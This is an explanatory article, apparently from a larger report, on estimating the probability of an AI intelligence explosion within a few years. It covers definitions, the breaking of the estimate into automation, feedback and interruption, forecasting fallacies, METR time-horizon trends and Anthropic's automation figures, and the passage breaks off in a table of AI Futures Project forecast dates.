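# How likely is an intelligence explosion within a few years? Expert, insider and public estimates

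## What an intelligence explosion is and what counts as one

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up in artificial intelligence (AI) progress. AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress that would have taken years takes months or less. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, how soon, and how far it would go. They also define the term differently, so a probability estimate means little unless the person giving it explains what would count as an intelligence explosion.

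The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the paper as the origin of what people later called the singularity. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also predicted that all this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

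Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, take ten years to do it, or find the next improvement much harder than the last. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed that the step repeats, with each system building a more capable successor. Most of the later dispute is about what happens as the step repeats.

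Good also started with a machine better than people at everything, but the loop needs only a machine that is good at AI research. In his account, superhuman intelligence comes first and sets off the explosion. In most current scenarios, superhuman intelligence is instead a result of the explosion, which fairly narrow AI systems set off by doing AI research.

Writers today mostly define the explosion by its speed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a Centre for the Governance of AI paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Situational Awareness' earlier *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimated that algorithms were improving about threefold a year, and that automated research might produce ten years of progress at that rate, roughly a hundred-thousand-fold gain,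 in one year. Nobody has fixed a minimum speed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls any exact threshold "fairly arbitrary" and does not pick one.

The word "explosion" does not imply endless growth. In some mathematical models, a quantity reaches infinity on a particular date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that such a model might fit for a while and then fail as progress runs into some limit.

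### How AI gets better, and why copies matter

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, an enormous computation that runs on specialised chips, so one way to make AI better is to buy more chips. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and the resulting ability, and companies have spent accordingly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

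Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computation. A company that trains on four times the computation, with algorithms three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability the size of that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models.

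Algorithms come from people who have ideas, write code to try them, run experiments and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, divides this work into coding and "research taste", the knack of choosing good directions and experiments and learning from them. Experiments also need chips, so a lab with unlimited programmers but few spare chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. For this reason, further gains in coding matter less and less in the model.

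By GovAI's count, only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today, and no company can double its supply of them in a month. But a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its chips allow, and GovAI suggests that automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Ord expresses the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher therefore doubles the number that can run on the same chips. This effect can compound, because the larger workforce can look for the next such algorithm.

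A million copies would be less than a million times as productive as one, because they would duplicate one another's work, use up the easier ideas and compete for the same chips to run experiments.

### Five things that people run together

When AI only helps researchers, a person still picks the problem and judges the result. There are two ways to measure this help. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The pace of progress is how fast overall AI capability improves compared with its earlier rate, so "2x" means two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. Labour uplift is the larger number, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a 1.7-fold gain in pace as much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in employee productivity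 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do without close human direction. Research is fully automated when that share reaches 100%. Even full automation would not speed up research if the AI systems were no better, faster or more numerous than the people they replaced.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost everything and cases where the gains fade quickly. One of Ord's examples is the use of AI in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, so in this sense the loop began years ago. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses a stricter standard in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepting that the loop has no single starting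 moment but finding it useful to mark the point where it has begun "in earnest", with humans less and less involved and progress set to keep accelerating. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses the same problem of distinguishing routine AI development from "true" recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. A model that edits the training code for a different model is not improving itself in any ordinary sense, though Ord's usage includes this case too.

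An intelligence explosion is one possible result of that loop, in which years of progress take months or less. The name can mislead. Ord points out that recent models often keep AI at roughly the level of a human researcher and track how efficiently it runs, so the number of AI researchers grows enormously but their intelligence does not. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

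Superintelligence is a level of ability. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI might reach that level through decades of ordinary progress, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion might also stop short of it. Outcomes in the group's simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to progress fizzling out while the company waits for more chips.

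### The milestones forecasters use

"Fully automated" is hard to check from outside, and perhaps from inside too. The AI Futures Project therefore describes two of its main milestones as choices a company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the current wording for coding, and the group's November 2026 post gives the wording for the later milestones. The 2025 model has more exact versions.

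| Milestone | In plain words | More exact version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, it matches the output of all the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the computing power, its research taste equals that of a staff made up entirely of top researchers; it also qualifies as an Automated Coder |
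| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at once |

The first two tests compare AI alone with humans alone, leaving out the option a real company would probably prefer, which is to keep both. So a company could have an Automated Coder and still employ engineers who are worth their salaries. In the 2025 model, the Superhuman AI Researcher is described as making all human researchers obsolete. That is a stronger claim than the choice in the table, so the meaning of a forecast date for this milestone depends on which of the two the forecaster has in mind.

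None of the milestones is defined in terms of speed. In the 2025 model, the intelligence explosion is the stage after the Superhuman AI Researcher, and it can fail. Lifland and colleagues titled their November post with a prediction that the explosion will probably happen in 2027, but in the text they mostly forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. They have reasons for expecting that milestone to lead to an explosion, but someone who doubts those reasons could accept the date in the text and reject the title.

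### Three hard cases

Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as it used to. Hardly anyone would call that an intelligence explosion, although two years of progress in twelve months literally fits the description "years compressed into months". If the speed stayed doubled, the AI that people had expected at the end of 2030 would arrive at the end of 2028, which would upset a lot of plans but would not be an explosion. The doubling could still be the beginning of one, depending on how much of the speed-up came from AI and on whether the faster progress produces AI that speeds up the work again, which the doubling alone can't show.

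A company might automate all its research, make a year's worth of progress in a month, twelve times its previous pace, and then slow to its old pace because the easy improvements have gone. The total gain would be small. At the rate in the Situational Awareness essay, a year of algorithmic progress raises efficiency about threefold, while a GPT-sized jump takes a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The burst would fall short of the years-into-months definition because it delivered only one year of progress. In the AI Futures Project's terms, it would be an explosion that fizzled. Davidson and colleagues do not require progress to keep accelerating, and they allow that a single large leap in pace, when AI replaces human researchers, could be enough. On their usage, the same twelvefold pace would have a good claim to the name if it lasted six months and delivered six years' worth of progress.

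Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could speed up its own progress by writing better AI software, designing better chips or, with robots, building more chips. A software intelligence explosion uses better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. If the gains also need better chip designs, they call it an AI-technology explosion, and if they need more factories as well, a full-stack explosion. These feedback loops have different delays, because training a new leading model takes about three months, while getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a new stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

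A steep rise driven by AI-run chip factories would therefore be an intelligence explosion if it got fast enough, but not a software one. It would be much harder to fit into "a few years", although Davidson and colleagues note that AI might shorten the delays. If people built the factories without any help from AI, the rise would not count, however steep it was. A sceptic who thinks software improvements will run out has a reason to doubt the quickest kind of explosion, but could still expect a slower one later.

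### The same facts, different answers

Some definitions cover technological progress in general. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, concerned technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had automated most research and development. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes a century of technological progress in just a few years.

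Two people can agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether it counts as an intelligence explosion. Suppose that in 2028 one company hands all its AI research to AI systems. The research runs at five times the old pace for eight months, then settles at twice the old pace, while other industries carry on much as before. Someone who defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months would say yes, because the company made forty months of progress in eight. Someone who uses the survey's wording would say no, because technology in general did not speed up tenfold. Someone who requires each advance to arrive faster than the last would also say no, because the pace jumped once and did not keep rising.

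The conditions attached to a forecast can change the estimate as much as the definition does. Lifland and colleagues forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Someone who thinks an explosion is 60% likely on that assumption, but sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it, should put the overall probability at 40%. The deadline can also be read in different ways, since "within a few years" might mean that the explosion has started by then or that it has finished. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they give a date, including the arrival of AI with a particular ability, humans dropping out of AI research, effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

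Careful wording would remove disagreements of this sort, but others would remain. After a workshop, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in January 2026 that experts had no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and CSET warned that new data on automation may not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

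## How the probability is put together from separate questions

There has never been an intelligence explosion, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. A probability for one is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant, when the surgeon put the patient's chance of survival at 70% with no earlier transplants to go by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers often model a person's opinions as a set of such probabilities, and learning as updating them. So a forecaster who moves from 10% to 30% on new evidence wasn't necessarily unreasonable before.

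Bets can reveal how likely someone thinks an event is. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an intelligence explosion happens by the end of 2029. Someone who would pay at most $24 for it is treating the event as 24% likely. But a bet can't elicit a probability for an event that nobody can verify, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. An intelligence explosion comes close to being unverifiable, because people disagree about what counts as one and much of the evidence would be inside companies. The price would also depend on what the buyer thought money would be worth afterwards.

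Surveys that ask for the probability directly need careful wording. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions across many subjects. Participants gave the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which is three times the earlier pace. The question used a hypothetical panel of experts, comparing the models' economic value, to settle whether two very different models performed equally well. Some participants still seem to have interpreted the question in different ways.

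A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One event can't show this, so the evidence has to come from the forecaster's record on other questions. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be uninformative. If half of a hundred questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A forecaster who answers 80% to every eventual "yes" and 20% to every eventual "no" is badly calibrated, because the events they called 80% likely always happened, but their answers were closer to the outcome on every question.

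Some critics distrust numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call them "pseudo-quantification". titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that we can learn little from data on today's AI about the future technology that people worry about. Their criticism also partly applies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because nobody has seen what happens after AI research is fully automated. Splitting the estimate into separate questions doesn't fix this, but it makes it easier to see which part is a guess.

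### Three factors

The estimate splits naturally into automation, feedback and interruption:

P(explosion by a date) = P(automation) × P(feedback, given automation) × P(no interruption, given both)

"Automation" means that AI systems do all AI research, early enough for an intelligence explosion to follow within a few years. "Feedback" means that the automated research speeds up further research enough to compress years of progress into months. "No interruption" means that nothing, such as a deliberate slowdown, a chip shortage or a war, stops the process.

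GovAI lists four frictions that could slow the process: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Most of these belong under feedback, but chip shortages are easy to count twice. The everyday scarcity of chips for experiments is a reason to lower the feedback figure, while a blockade that cuts off the supply counts as an interruption.

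People can also mistake an estimate of one factor for the overall probability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulation runs. That figure concerns only feedback. It has no date attached and doesn't account for interruptions.

Here are two invented forecasters, whose numbers are only there to show the arithmetic.

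| | Automation | Feedback | No interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish forecaster | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Sceptic | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Sceptic, with the bullish automation figure | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Sceptic, with the bullish feedback figure | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of three, mostly because of automation. If the sceptic accepted the other's answer on automation alone, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 8% to 19%. Accepting only the other's answer on feedback would raise it to just 10%. The two should therefore focus their debate on when AI can take over the research.

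With other inputs, feedback could matter most. Doubling any factor doubles the answer, so a factor matters more when people's estimates of it differ by a larger ratio. Adding ten percentage points therefore has a larger effect on a small estimate than on a large one. For the sceptic, ten more points on automation raise the result from 8% to about 11%, while ten more on "no interruption" raise it to 9%.

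### Why the factors move together

The feedback figure has to be the chance of feedback given that automation has happened, which may be quite different from the chance as it looks today. Suppose the bullish forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research is the kind of work AI systems can do easily. If it is, automation by the date is 90% likely, and there is an 80% chance that the research would be self-reinforcing. If it isn't, the figures are 30% and 20%. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of automation is 60% and the chance of feedback is 50%, as in the table.

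Multiplying those averages gives 30%. But the chance of both automation and feedback is 72% in the easy case and 6% in the hard case, which averages to 39%. Automation would be evidence that the research was easy, so the right probability for feedback, given automation, is 65%. Multiplying the 39% by 0.8 for no interruption gives 31%, against the 24% in the table. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the lower answer uses the average probability of feedback instead of its probability given automation.

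Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this mistake with the case of Sally Clark, a British mother charged with murder after two of her baby sons died suddenly. Brothers share genes and a home, so one natural death can make a second more likely. Multiplying the probability of one such death by itself leaves out this link and makes two look almost impossible.

For interruptions, the direction of the dependence is less clear. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before he considered a pause in AI development realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause in time. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.6 would give 12%, but he stayed at about 20%, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, where AI arrives later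 and with more warning. If so, a pause is less likely in a world with early automation, and the probability of no interruption should be raised. But early automation might also frighten governments into acting, in which case the probability should be lowered.

### Too many steps, or too good a story

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this a clear case of a general error, since almost anything looks improbable if you multiply the probabilities of enough stages. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

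Yudkowsky blames three habits. First, people multiply probabilities based on what they know today, when they should estimate each one as if every earlier stage had already happened. Someone who has watched Trump win four stages should have changed their mind about him, but it's hard to change your mind enough when the wins are only imaginary. Second, people forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident.

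The last habit could distort this estimate a lot. Suppose someone who judges automation 60% likely splits it into four steps: coding, running experiments, choosing research directions and managing long projects. If they give each step 80%, which sounds reasonable, their estimate for automation falls to 41%. To keep it at 60%, they would have to give each step about 88%.

The product also leaves out other routes to an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every research task, but an explosion can still happen if its share of the tasks and its running efficiency both rise fast enough. If the bullish forecaster gives such a route a 10% chance when full automation doesn't happen, and keeps the 80% chance of no interruption, that adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about three points, to the 24%.

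Multiplying the probabilities is still a valid method. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference entry on the idea, calls it a "purported" fallacy. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Three factors, each conditional on the ones before, leave much less room for the error than six or ten. It's still worth estimating the overall probability directly as well, because if the two answers are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

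People also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply along a chain of independent events, which van Gelder (2016) discusses in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. If a burglar has a 90% chance of picking each of ten independent locks, the chance of opening all ten is only 35%, which is lower than most people would guess. A detailed story makes this worse, because each added detail (the company automates coding in March, hands over its research in June, has superintelligence by Christmas) makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Judging the whole story likelier than one of its parts is the conjunction error. Alexander worked on "AI 2027", probably the best-known story of this kind, and recalls giving only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as it described.

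Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can also misuse the multiple-stage method, by multiplying the chances of failure. If five companies are trying to automate research and each has a 70% chance of failing, multiplying gives a 17% chance that all five fail, so it looks 83% likely that at least one succeeds. But the companies use similar methods and chips, so an obstacle that stops one may well stop the others, which would make the chance that all five fail higher than 17%.

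### Forecasts with an "if"

Many published estimates leave out one of the factors on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Alexander's dates assume no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. A forecast that assumes no interruptions of any kind sets that factor to 1. On that basis, the bullish forecaster would publish 30% and the sceptic 10%, without either changing their mind. Someone who compared the 30% with another person's unconditional 24% would mistake a difference in assumptions for a disagreement.

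Other forecasts assume that AI reaches some level of ability. In METR's August 2025 survey, the median chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So most of the gap between the groups seems to have come from disagreement over whether AI would get that good. The survey had so few participants that a few different answers could shift the medians.

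A person's overall and conditional probabilities constrain each other. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% if AI can manage the month-long projects can't consistently put the chance of AI managing them above about 44%, because 0.18 × 0.44 is about 8%. The survey also included a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The condition is close to automation, so these answers are about feedback, although a threefold acceleration is a lower bar than most definitions of an intelligence explosion.

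### From a median date to a probability

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the forecast was wrong. A single date doesn't show whether the forecaster expected to be off by one year or by fifty. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites this forecast before treating the timing of an intelligence explosion as a spread of possible dates.

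A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and he gives a 25% chance of it by 2027 and 75% by 2045. Spreading the 25 percentage points between 2027 and 2034 evenly over those seven years gives about a 36% chance by 2030. In his most likely scenario, this AI arrives in 2031. His median is three years later because he also gives a lot of probability to very late dates.

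If a forecaster gives only a median date, converting it to a probability by an earlier date requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over time. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster's median is the end of 2031. If the chance of the event in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant, it is about 13%, which gives 24% by the end of 2028. Someone with the same median who is sure that the work needs at least three more years would give 0% by that date.

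Some forecasters have no median date for an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks it has only a 40% chance of ever happening can't name a date by which it's 50% likely. If asked for a date anyway, they will probably give their median date assuming the explosion happens. If that date is 2031, their probability of an explosion by 2031 is half of 40%, or 20%.

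## When AI could take over AI research

The first factor, automation, depends on how soon AI systems can do all AI research. Nobody can directly observe how close that is, so forecasters extend trends, mainly in the length of the tasks AI can complete and in the share of research that AI leads at one company, Anthropic.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

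METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The AI system then tries each task six times. METR plots its success rate against the human times and fits an S-shaped curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

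OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do.

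The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer. A person who already knew the code would need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

### Why the measure is getting harder to use

METR is short of tasks that the best models fail. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks raised that limit, but raising it again will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200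 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

With so few long tasks, small decisions change the results. The January change of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were largely the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

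Errors in the horizons themselves have a limited effect on a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. An error in the doubling time would matter more, because it would affect every future doubling. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

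Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of an hour, so some of the growth between them was in the easier range. Growth since then has all been above that range.

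For research, the biggest gap in the measure is judgement. Companies train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need this kind of judgement, though an Automated Coder might not.

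### Tasks inside the companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well AI does their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these figures discredit the forecasts. One extrapolation from METR's data put the length of task that the best AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length for OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length for Google's (about 9 minutes). The task length for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation.

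The gap is real, but the ratio of 133 overstates it. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. When Naam used each company's own model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 80% standard also makes AI look worse on real work, because some real tasks can't be completed as asked by anyone. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80%. In an addendum, Naam responds to this objection and to another, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies.

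At a 50% success rate, the gap is smaller. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated an even smaller gap, with horizons two or three times longer on METR's tasks than on randomly chosen company tasks. It also estimated that horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about twenty times METR's. If both estimates are right, the same AI's horizon varies about fiftyfold with the kind of work, so a single number can't show when it will be able to do every kind.

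Results are uneven within OpenAI's own work too. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate on checks of training runs, but a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks related to running trained models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The 46% is for shorter tasks without that direction, so human direction probably still helps a lot.

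### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research is already done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached level 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its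 most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Claude was therefore grading itself. If it graded generously, the 26% is too high, though the trend would be less distorted if it was equally generous throughout. The sample also includes only work that left a written record, so it misses things like a lunch conversation that ends a bad project, which may be more valuable than a hundred logged tasks.

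The projected date also depends on the curve used to extend the trend. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 100% in about February 2028. New technologies usually replace old ones along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points passes 90% in about February 2027. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

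### From delegated tasks to an explosion

Arvind Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, doesn't think the chart shows that an intelligence explosion is anywhere close. He separates six developments: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. For example, a researcher may delegate an experiment and then spend the afternoon fixing it, and a lab may automate every task on its list while people still decide what goes on it.

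Narayanan's main evidence comes from software companies, where many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code. A year earlier, many people expected that this would make output explode and programmers obsolete. These teams release software moderately faster, but they still need programmers, and it's unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same result as the level 4 line climbs towards 100%. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make that worse if similar models lead everyone to similar ideas.

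Arithmetic supports part of this. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the same staff would finish everything in 74% of the time, which is only 1.35 times as fast. Even if that share were 90%, they would be ten times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

The best reply is METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right, automation has already sped up progress there, whatever happened at software companies. But the estimate rests partly on test scores, and Narayanan could answer that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

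Narayanan's argument about the work in between also has a weakness. He says he is setting aside AI's present limits in creativity and judgement because AI may overcome them soon. But an AI with good research judgement could decide what needs doing next, which is much of the work he expects to be left to people. The argument is stronger if those limits last. Even then, it only rules out inferring automation from a rising level 4 line, and automation could still happen.

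### How the AI Futures Model turns a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of when AI could take over AI research. Its model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and projected when a company would have that much. A simplified version of the calculation, using METR's November figures, shows which assumptions matter.

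Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. If it needs a horizon of three working years instead, the date moves to spring 2029. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the 2019 to 2025 average, the one-year horizon would be reached in mid-2030.

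The doublings might also speed up. If each took 10% less time than the last, the one-year horizon would arrive in spring 2028, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. An infinite horizon means that beyond some level of skill, no task is too long. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues called the disagreement over this speedup a huge weakness of the method, along with the lack of an agreed horizon for an Automated Coder. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to one.

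They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

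The weak input is the current uplift, which Kokotajlo puts at 2, a judgement between two estimates. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. A third method, extrapolating company revenue, gave a similar date to the other two, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

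### How the dates moved

The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. The model covers the rows from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Artificial general intelligence | Most likely year 2027, median somewhat later | Most likely year 2027, median somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
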